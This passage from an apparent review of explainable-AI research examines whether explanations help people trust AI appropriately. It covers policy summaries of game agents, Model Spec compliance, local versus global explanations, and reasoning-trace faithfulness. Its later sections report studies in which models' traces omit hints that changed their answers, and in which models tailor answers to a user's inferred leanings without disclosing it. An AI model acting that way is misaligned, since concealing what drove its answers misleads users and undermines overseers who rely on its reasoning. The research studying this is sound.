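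Such a program has a policy, which determines its action in every state of the game. It also estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in state *s*, meaning the future reward it expects if it takes that action. HIGHLIGHTS measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and the worst action:

*I*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Suppose there is room for two clips and the program passes through four states in this order. A power pellet lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a short time.

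| State | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 210 | 205 | 5 |
| Ghost close behind | 190 | 20 | 170 |
| Power pellet within reach | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| Another power pellet within reach | 420 | 160 | 260 |

Suppose a summary has room for two states, and a program encounters a corridor, a ghost and then two similar power pellets. HIGHLIGHTS keeps the first two states, then replaces the least important state in the summary whenever a more important one appears. The first power pellet replaces the corridor and the second replaces the ghost, so the viewer sees two nearly identical clips and never sees how the program escapes a ghost. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary, so the second power pellet replaces the first and the ghost stays in. Each clip also includes the moments just before and after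 the chosen state, because a single frame would mean little.

Amir and Amir tested this on three programs of different skill, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty online workers saw clips of two programs at a time, without the scores, and chose which should play for them. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. The odds of choosing the better program were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people in the comparison that should have been easiest, perhaps because the best program took more risks early in the game. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS when the two programs were hardest to tell apart.

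However, people's confidence didn't reliably follow their success. In the second experiment, they chose much better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it leaves out. By contrast, *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a separate experiment in which people's trust matched the agent's performance fairly well. They saw states where one action was far better than the others, then said whether they trusted the policy and when they would take control.

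These summaries have two serious weaknesses. First, the importance scores come from the agent's own estimates, so a badly trained agent may fail to mark the states where it is about to make a bad mistake. Second, *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in their important states but differ greatly in overall ability. Amir and Amir also left it to later work to study whether viewers can predict an agent's next action, a stricter test of a mental model than picking the better of two players.

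A coding agent built on a language model doesn't normally supply a value for every possible action, so HIGHLIGHTS can't be applied to it directly. *Taxi* (2026) sorts agents' steps into types of behaviour and maps which type tends to follow which. In a task of checking code for vulnerabilities, Gemini 2.5 Pro often reached its verdict right after reading the suspicious code, while Claude and DeepSeek tended to first consult a tool that lists vulnerability patterns.

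With 29 types of behaviour, knowing the current type reduced uncertainty about the next from 4.2 to 3.3 bits, equivalent to narrowing it from about 18 equally likely possibilities to about 10. Such a map can give a user a fair idea of an agent's habits, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will do next.

### Published accounts of intended behaviour

Some developers publish a general account of how their models should behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as part of making AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, a set of written principles that guides the model and makes the values behind it more transparent, according to 凤凰网's news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

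The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It now rests on five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The spec also contains a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, app developers give instructions within them, and users give instructions within the limits developers set.

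A reader can predict some behaviour from this. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, give the example of a developer who sets up a chatbot that must answer everything with a single haiku. If a user asks it for three haiku to choose from, someone who knows the chain of command should expect it to write only one.

A published specification describes how a model should behave, but the model may behave differently. Guo and Wolfe, who work on the Model Spec at OpenAI, tested six models on 596 short conversations covering 225 of its requirements. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The newest, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reached 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking these totals too seriously, because the conversations don't reflect how often each situation comes up or how much it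 matters. The test also didn't cover agents. 凤凰网 reported that when OpenAI published the October version of the Model Spec, the company acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect it.

The difference between intention and action matters to an agent's user. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a September 2025 revision of the Model Spec added the principle that an agent should minimise irreversible actions and disclose them. If the developer with the tax bug used an OpenAI agent, she could reasonably expect its self-report to mention any such action. If it mentioned none, she would have to look at the trace, because she couldn't tell from the Model Spec whether the agent had taken none or had failed to disclose one.

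The document is also hard to use as a guide in difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach the reader what OpenAI wants when its principles conflict, which is when a user most needs help predicting the system's behavior. Anyone who memorized the document in September 2025 would also have had to update that knowledge at least four times by the end of October 2026, although Mowshowitz considers the latest version similar in substance to the old one.

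Guo and Wolfe tested models, so their results don't show whether people who read the Model Spec predict a model's behaviour better or trust it more appropriately. Experiments with shorter accounts offer only hints. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that a general message about language models can change people's beliefs about what these systems are, but that doesn't mean people can predict what the systems will do. In Orgill and colleagues' trial, a description of an AI grader raised students' opinion of its accuracy but didn't make them more willing to let it mark a test. To test a specification directly, researchers would ask people to predict a model's answers with and without the document, then compare the predictions with the model's actual answers. Readers who assumed that GPT-5.4 Thinking always followed the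 Model Spec would have been wrong in roughly one in eight of Guo and Wolfe's conversations.

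## Which serves trust better, explaining single decisions or teaching the general pattern?

The applicant the bank refused wants to know why, so she needs an explanation of her own case. The loan officer who handles her file has forty more to read this week. He would benefit more from a general theory of how the model behaves, because it would let him predict the model's answers and notice when one looks odd. Miller concentrates on explanations of single decisions.

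Reading explanations of single cases may not give the officer an accurate theory of the model, because the same factor can contribute different amounts for different applicants. Suppose he has read the first applicant's Shapley values, 0.35 for missed payments and 0.15 for low income. The next applicant has also missed payments, but her income is not low. The model puts her risk at 0.50, and without the missed payments it would be 0.20, so they contribute 0.30. If the officer had assumed that missed payments always add 0.35, he would have predicted 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55.

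At the bank's limit of 0.40, this mistake does no harm because both figures lead to a refusal. If the limit were 0.52, he would expect a refusal, but the model would approve the loan.

Both explanations are correct, because missed payments count for more in this model when income is low. An officer who compared the two cases could notice the difference of 0.05, but if a model uses ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 kinds of applicant to compare.

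A general account can be wrong about a single decision. The table of average effects lists missed payments at 0.35, which is wrong for the second applicant. The rule that the bank refuses everyone with missed payments fits both women, but few models are that simple.

Experiments comparing the two approaches have looked at whether people feel they understand the system, whether they can predict what it will do, and whether they trust it. The results differ enough that calling either approach better overall would be misleading.

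### Feeling that one understands

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave people many explanations of single predictions and checked what they had learned about the whole model. The participants acted as private lenders on a fictional website. Forty came from a university mailing list and worked under supervision on a video call, while 107 online workers did the task alone. A model made of 100 decision trees used seven features to estimate the risk that each borrower would default.

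The screen listed 16 loan requests at a time. It used Shapley values to colour features red if they raised the estimate and blue if they lowered it. Participants could load more requests, or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted. Most users of a real system would never get such a good chance to generalise from single cases.

Participants repeatedly rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant knowing which features the model used, a 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and a 7 meant also knowing how much each value mattered and how the features interacted. These are the average ratings after each stage:

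| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Took a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the test's eight questions asked which of five bands the model's estimate would fall into, and the other two asked which of three borrowers the model would rate as the highest or lowest risk. Supervised participants got 2.85 right on average and online workers got 2.66, while guessing would have averaged 1.86.

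Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002, after finding that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower once they had to explain how the devices worked. In the lending study, the supervised participants also lowered their ratings after writing an explanation. The online workers hardly did, perhaps because they had put in less effort. They spent 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, while the supervised participants spent 9.8 minutes.

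Taking the test did not significantly lower people's ratings of their own knowledge, even though they answered most of the questions wrongly. The ratings fell only after people saw the correct answers. A user who never gets such feedback could presumably keep overestimating their knowledge for a long time.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest where the false confidence came from. One decided that credit history alone determined the prediction, then loaded more requests and found an exception. Others remembered fragments, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed another feature that mattered. They understood each case but couldn't tell how typical it was.

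Local explanations may deserve less of the blame than these results suggest. The online workers rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, so most of their confidence came from looking at a list of predictions, and the explanations added only 0.42. Nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, so the explanations may have improved people's predictions. Also, people who gave a rating of 4 were claiming to know which features matter most, not to be able to place a borrower in the right band.

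The experiment also didn't test a global explanation on any group, and one might have produced the same illusion or a worse one. *Explaining Models* (2019), a study of how people judge a model's fairness, found that global explanations seemed to make people more confident in their understanding than local ones did, though this doesn't mean people understood more.

Two recent studies found little difference. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote explanations to accompany charts of how other models worked. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.364 points for charts of single decisions and 0.323 for charts of the whole model. These figures measure how much the text helped with each kind of chart, not how well people understood the charts themselves.

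In the other study, *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), eight people with long experience of strategy games rated both kinds of explanation. The explanations were of a program that had learned to play MicroRTS, a simple war game in which each side gathers resources, builds barracks and produces fighting units. The global explanation is a graph whose arrows show causes and effects across many games. For example, an arrow from barracks to light units means that more barracks lead to more light units. The local version covers one moment of play and puts a number on each arrow. In one position, ranged units reduced the enemy's heavy units with a strength of −0.88, compared with −0.55 for the program's own heavy units.

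The experts rated the local version 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand, and the global graph 4.50. The gap was wider for including enough information, where the local version scored 4.38 and the global graph 3.75. But the global graph had no numbers on its arrows, and one expert wanted at least an indication of whether each effect was positive or negative. The experts may have marked the graph down for this missing detail rather than for its scope.

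So neither approach is clearly better at making people feel they understand. That feeling would be a poor reason to choose one anyway, because the lenders' ratings had little to do with their answers.

### Predicting what the system will do

The most careful comparisons of how well each approach helps people predict an AI's behavior used agents that learned to play games or steer a simulated vehicle, not language models. A local explanation covers what such an agent did at one moment, so researchers must also choose which moments to show people. That choice is itself a kind of global explanation, because a good selection can convey the agent's general strategy.

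In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) varied the two kinds of explanation separately, using agents that played *Pac-Man*. Participants saw either clips that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV algorithm had selected for importance and variety, or clips of situations that were likely to come up in play. Half of each group also saw saliency maps of the screen. All participants then judged which of two agents played better and described individual agents' strategies.

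People who saw the important moments did significantly better on both tasks and were more satisfied. The saliency maps helped people identify some of what an agent paid attention to, but in most cases made no significant difference to their performance. The experiment shows that choosing the moments well helped more than adding saliency maps to them. Because every participant saw clips of some kind, it doesn't show how people would do with only a saliency map for one decision.

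Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, repeated the design with a different local explanation and got nearly the opposite result. They suspected that saliency maps had failed because a map shows where an agent is looking but not what it wants. Reward decomposition shows what it wants. The agent learns a separate value for each type of reward *c*, and adds these up to get the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of an action:

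*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *Q*<sub>*c*</sub>(*s*, *a*).

Suppose a driving agent gets rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane, and has to choose between two actions:

| Action | From changing lanes | From speeding up | From the right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Speed up | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |

The agent changes lanes because 10 is more than 9. A bar chart of the first row would show a viewer that the agent expects most of its reward from changing lanes. Unlike many explanations, the bars are also faithful, because the agent uses these numbers to choose.

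Septon and colleagues tested 127 people on driving agents and 159 on *Pac-Man* agents. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, such as whether it gave more weight to speed or to the right-hand lane. The bars significantly improved their answers for both kinds of agent. Selecting important moments helped only in *Pac-Man*, and adding that selection to the bars made no significant difference overall.

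The combination may still have helped in hard cases. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, so its priorities were fairly close. People who saw important moments with bars judged it correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for ordinary moments with bars, 26% for important moments without bars and 18% for ordinary moments without bars. The first two figures are too imprecise to show a real difference.

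This is weaker evidence for local explanations than it looks, because the test suited the bars. The questions were about priorities among rewards, and the bars displayed exactly those rewards, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. People also saw the bars for eight driving situations or five *Pac-Man* situations, so they had several local explanations to generalise from. Someone with a single bar chart might have done worse, for the same reason that one loan explanation doesn't reveal the bank's rule.

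People who answered better did not feel correspondingly more confident. Confidence and satisfaction were the same in every driving group. In *Pac-Man*, the people with bars understood the agents better than those who saw important moments without bars, but the two groups were about equally satisfied.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared local, global and combined explanations. The agent had to steer to a goal without hitting anything, while an attacker sometimes forced it to take bad actions. The local explanation gave the agent's expected reward and collision risk at particular moments. The global explanation was a graph that grouped similar situations, described each group in plain English, and showed which actions led from one group to another. The combined version added the reward and risk estimates to the graph and marked which actions served safety.

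The 270 participants were divided equally among nine conditions, one for each kind of explanation and each of three ways of protecting the agent. They answered three questions about an attacked agent with no protection and the same three about a protected one: what it would do when the risk was high, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also said which of the two agents was safer. Pooled over the three kinds of protection, the shares of correct answers were:

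| | Local | Global | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the unprotected agent | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| Questions about the protected agent | 69% | 74% | 77% |
| Picking the safer agent | 70% | 84% | 81% |

Local explanations came last on all three measures. Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined version was the most effective, but it beat the global graph on the protected agent by ten answers out of 270, which could easily be chance, and it did slightly worse than the global graph on picking the safer agent.

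The graph's advantage on that last measure comes almost entirely from one kind of protection, where 40% of people picked the safer agent with local explanations and 83% with the graph. For the other two kinds, the difference was about three percentage points, and local explanations were ahead in one of them. Shefin and colleagues suggest that the graph helped because it showed whether the agent reached the goal. If so, many people may have chosen correctly by looking at the outcome, without needing to understand the agent's behaviour.

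The graphs themselves were not very accurate. For an agent that was neither attacked nor protected, the combined graph matched the agent's action 63% of the time. The match rate fell to 43% with an attacker, and was between 32% and 34% for the protected agents. A person could read such a graph perfectly and still be wrong about what the agent will do next, much as a reader of the bank's average effects would be wrong about the second applicant.

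Zhang and colleagues also tested prediction, in a very small study. Eight experts predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS. They got eight out of eight questions right with the local causal models and four out of eight without them. Without these models, the experts still had Shapley-based feature scores and could look back at earlier positions, so the study compared two kinds of local explanation and did not test the global graph.

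### Building a general theory from single cases

The lenders in Chromik and colleagues' study had to choose which cases to look at and when to stop. In *X-ToM*, Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019) built a program that makes those choices for the user. It finds body parts in photographs of people and works out what they are doing. It can spot an arm directly, infer an upper body from the arm and torso, or look for a leg based on where the lower body is.

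The user sees a blurred photograph and has to decide, for example, whether the person in it is walking or running. When the user asks where a body part is, the program unblurs a circle around the evidence it used. It updates its estimate of what the user has understood and uses this to choose the position, size and sharpness of the next circle. Akula and colleagues trained the program with online workers, rewarding explanations that satisfied users and led them to correct, confident answers without revealing too much.

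They then divided 120 psychology students with no background in computer vision into three groups. One used X-ToM, another saw the program's answers with saliency maps, and the third saw only the answers. Afterwards, the students looked at new photographs and predicted what the program would detect and what it would miss. In simplified form, their scores were:

justified positive trust = successes the user predicted / all successes

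justified negative trust = failures the user predicted / all failures.

If the program finds eight body parts and misses two, a user who expects it to find all ten scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. A user therefore can't do well on both measures by always expecting the program to succeed. Doing well on both is close to appropriate trust, although the students only made predictions and never had to depend on the program.

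The X-ToM group scored significantly higher on both measures. Students who saw saliency maps did no better than those who saw only the answers. X-ToM's local explanations helped people predict new cases, which is also the purpose of a general theory.

It is less clear that fitting the explanations to the user made the difference. Students who used X-ToM could also ask questions, and they saw the program's three ways of finding body parts, which the test then asked about. A saliency map offers neither. Akula and colleagues also trained a version without the estimate of the user's understanding. Its users identified the blurred scene almost as often (77.1% compared with 81.3%) but needed 28 circles on average instead of 10.5, so the estimate made the explanations much more efficient. The researchers don't report whether users of the simpler version were worse at predicting what the program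 would detect.

Learning this way also took time. In a follow-up with eight people, predictions improved significantly only after about two and a half sessions for what the program could spot directly, and after about four and a half for the two indirect methods.

These experiments suggest that general accounts help prediction more than a saliency map or a pair of risk estimates does, and that the content of a local explanation can matter more than its scope. Reward bars and X-ToM's circles helped because they showed something that applied to other cases, such as which rewards guided the agent's choices or how the program found an arm. A highlighted patch of screen or a contribution of 0.35 usually doesn't show anything that applies beyond the single case.

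### What happens to trust

Very few of these experiments measured trust as a willingness to depend on the system. Shefin and colleagues use "trust" to mean how well people understood the explanations and how closely those explanations matched the agent. Zhang and colleagues did ask about trust, with average answers between 4.00 and 4.75 out of 5, but only for the local models. One of their three statements was "The explanations provided are consistent with the agents' strategies", which a person could agree with even if they would never rely on the agent.

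The available comparisons mostly show no difference in rated trust between explaining single decisions (local explanations) and teaching the general pattern (global ones). In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, the added text raised trust by 0.256 points for local charts and 0.255 for global ones. Participants in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) had both kinds of explanation and, when choosing between models, based their choices on each about equally often. They trusted the more certain model more, as they should have, but the study doesn't show which kind of explanation was responsible.

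The contrast is clearer in judgements of fairness. *Explaining Models* found that global explanations generally made a model seem fairer, while local ones were better at exposing unequal treatment of different cases. For example, someone who sees both loan applicants' explanations can ask why missed payments counted 0.35 against the poorer woman and only 0.30 against the other, a difference that the table of averages doesn't show. If the difference is unjustified, the local explanations should lower trust in the bank, and the reassuring general account would be the worse one.

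The disappointed students in Kizilcec's study partly fit this contrast, since a general account of the grading procedure raised their trust and details of their own case lowered it again. An experiment that counts only higher trust as success will favour general accounts, even where people have good reason to worry. Sunny notes that unstable local explanations can also lower trust, which may be the fault of the explanation method rather than the system.

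Outside high-stakes decisions, people may use explanations of single decisions (local) and of the general pattern (global) for different things. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) examines a program that recommends research papers. Its global explanation was a sidebar with the 80 terms that most influenced a user's recommendations, which the user could turn up or down. Its local explanation gave two to four terms for a single paper. In an exploratory study, 15 researchers used each kind separately and 15 others used both together.

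Participants given both kinds of explanation felt more able to say how the recommendations should improve, but the difference was not significant after Radensky and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. A second study with 30 people found a difference in the same direction. It also suggested that the global explanation alone was better than both together for quickly spotting irrelevant or missing papers.

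Nine of the 30 people in the first study forgot about the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one person said this about the global explanation. A flaw in the interface may have been partly responsible. One researcher who was surprised by a relevant paper found the local explanation "useful for me to check out why that paper was recommended". Local explanations ought to help most with surprising recommendations like this one, but an average over a whole session would hardly show that benefit.

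The local explanations in this program were also slightly random, because the designers varied the terms to give users more of them to adjust. People who also had the sidebar wanted less variety, perhaps because they could adjust the recommendations there and preferred the local terms to be consistent.

People may not need a general explanation of how a model works when they can check its predictions themselves. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that such explanations improved understanding in some studies, and in one also raised trust and reduced excessive trust, while in others they only added work. They tended to help when people judged predictions from tables of data, such as the risk that an offender would commit another crime, but not when people could read the text behind a prediction and reach their own conclusion.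 Someone checking a program that sorts film reviews can read the review, but the loan officer can't tell from a file whether a risk of 0.50 is right. The studies differed in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

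## Do a language model's explanations help people trust the right answers?

Language models explain their answers without a tool like LIME, often without being asked. Suppose the developer asks a chatbot whether her shop has to charge sales tax on delivery fees. It says yes and gives three confident paragraphs of reasons. She knows little about tax law, so she has to judge the answer mostly by those paragraphs.

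She might be reading the reasoning trace the model wrote before its answer, a summary of that trace, or an explanation the model wrote after its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users only what seem to be summaries, not the actual traces.

A summary can leave out much of a model's reasoning. In one of their examples, a model works out an integral. The trace includes a rule for integrals of that form, a derivation to check that the rule always holds, and each step of the integration. The summary includes only the rule and the result, given "after performing the necessary calculations". A reader who knows some calculus could check the reasoning in the trace, but with the summary they could only decide whether to believe it.

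None of these texts has to be faithful to the process that produced the answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues against after-the-fact explanations. A model produces them the same way it produced the answer, by predicting one piece of text after another. If it has no access to the calculations behind the answer, its explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar mentions the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes.

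A faithful explanation is possible in principle, because a model continuing a conversation reuses some of its internal calculations from the earlier text. But nothing in the procedure guarantees that the explanation will be faithful.

### What a reasoning trace can leave out

A reasoning trace is more plausibly faithful because it comes before the answer and can influence it. Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the trace never mentions it, the trace has left out something that influenced the answer.

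In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning traces that acknowledged its influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures are approximate because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

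Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers that users would normally read. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't see the hint acknowledged.

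Material that an agent looks up can also influence its answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received information about the user's leanings, either in the user's message or through a tool that fetched emails, notes or similar records. For all 15 models, the reasoning trace was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the information came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. Traces also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it.

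Some of the traces that don't mention the user's preference may still be faithful, because the preference didn't influence the answer. Between 43% and 58% of the answers in each condition matched the user's preference, and each preference had only two sides, so some answers probably matched by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the information.

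Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to hint tests more generally, because a trace compresses a very large calculation into a short text and so may be incomplete without being false. They took traces that never mentioned the hint and replaced them with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. The traces whose removal changed the answer had contributed to it, but by the same test many other traces had not.

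The researchers also had models answer the same question repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. This suggests that the model could mention the hint but often left it out. For hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts hardly raised that chance. The objection is a good one about what "unfaithful" should mean, but the developer, who reads only one trace, may still miss the hint's influence.

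Even a faithful trace wouldn't settle her question. As *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out, a trace can reflect exactly what the model relied on and still be incorrect. If the chatbot based its answer on a tax rule from another country, a faithful trace would help her only if she noticed that the rule didn't apply to her.

### Which flaws readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested what readers notice by deliberately putting errors in explanations. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and short description of a social situation, along with a model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest skipped an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much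 they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that people trust flawed reasoning when they agree with the verdict, and agreement and trust did rise and fall together. But trust also dropped by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or made-up information, so readers did respond to its quality, though they were worse at catching omissions.

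This is a serious weakness because the hint tests suggest that reasoning traces typically err by leaving things out. Even 39% is probably too high an estimate for everyday use, since participants could compare the description with the picture and the question prompted them to look for errors. A user whose chatbot has tailored an answer to her old emails without telling her has nothing to compare the trace with.

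People also found fewer errors when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", although they didn't trust it more. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people talked to a chatbot about personal problems. It showed either no thinking, emotionally supportive thinking or thinking that conveyed expertise, and people's trust in it differed between the versions. A designer can therefore change how much people trust a chatbot by changing the tone of its displayed thinking, without improving its advice.

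### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 participants 40 questions each, with a model's answer and, in most cases, its explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, but the experiment is about readers as much as models.

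AUC measures how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that, given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a person gave the right one the higher probability of being correct. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers, which users don't normally see, had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. So those probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, and the explanations conveyed little of it.

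People were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers. The experiment probably exaggerates this, because the researchers chose questions on which the model's confidence ranged from near-certainty to near-guessing. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so someone who reasonably expected it to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words. Short ones made people more confident than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But the extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

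Wording that matched the model's internal confidence did help. The researchers selected cases where an explanation began with "I am not sure" and the model's probability was low, or with "I am sure" and it was high. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Someone who recognises that option A is doubtful may still not know whether to pick B, C or D, and when participants overruled the model, they were right only 33% of the time.

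### Explanations, sources and contradictions

When a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong, a person who rejects its answer is left with the right one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used questions like this, including whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its 308 participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The sources were real and mostly accurate.

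The last two columns of the table are calculated from the agreement rates. They give the share of questions that people would get right with an AI that is right 50% or 90% of the time:

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct with a 50% AI | Correct with a 90% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
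| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen surprising facts that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible.

People agreed with the model's answers more often when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. This is over-reliance, since the explanations led people to accept more wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate trust requires.

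Whether over-reliance does more harm than good depends on the AI's accuracy. With Theta, sources alone gave the best results. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, explanations alone would beat sources alone, because people would agree with the AI more often and it would usually be right. This assumes that people's agreement rates would stay the same, which they might not once people noticed how accurate the AI was. Explanations that make people agree more often could therefore improve average results while making the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

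Explanations also satisfied people's curiosity. When Theta gave only a correct answer, 71.4% of people said they would be likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28.2% when it included an explanation. The drop was almost as large for wrong answers, where a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so the difference could partly come from the questions themselves.

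In an earlier part of the research, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them thought its explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers, especially when the explanations included sources or step-by-step working. A few who knew more about language models firmly rejected this. One said ChatGPT had learned to give answers that "look like an explanation".

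### An experiment with hard science problems

Palod and colleagues tested reasoning traces, which Kim and colleagues did not. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They expected participants to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered half of each person's problems correctly and half incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

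Each participant saw one of five presentations. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw R1's full reasoning traces, and a third saw GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces. A separate model, DeepSeek V3, wrote explanations for the other two groups. The fourth group saw explanations of why the answer was correct, which the model was told to write even when the answer was wrong. The fifth group saw arguments for and against the answer.

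The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted.

Each group was meant to have 25 people, but the published percentages imply that two groups had 24. The answer-only group accepted 58 of its 96 right answers and 52 of its 96 wrong ones. Its false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was therefore 52 out of 110, or 47.3%.

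| Shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
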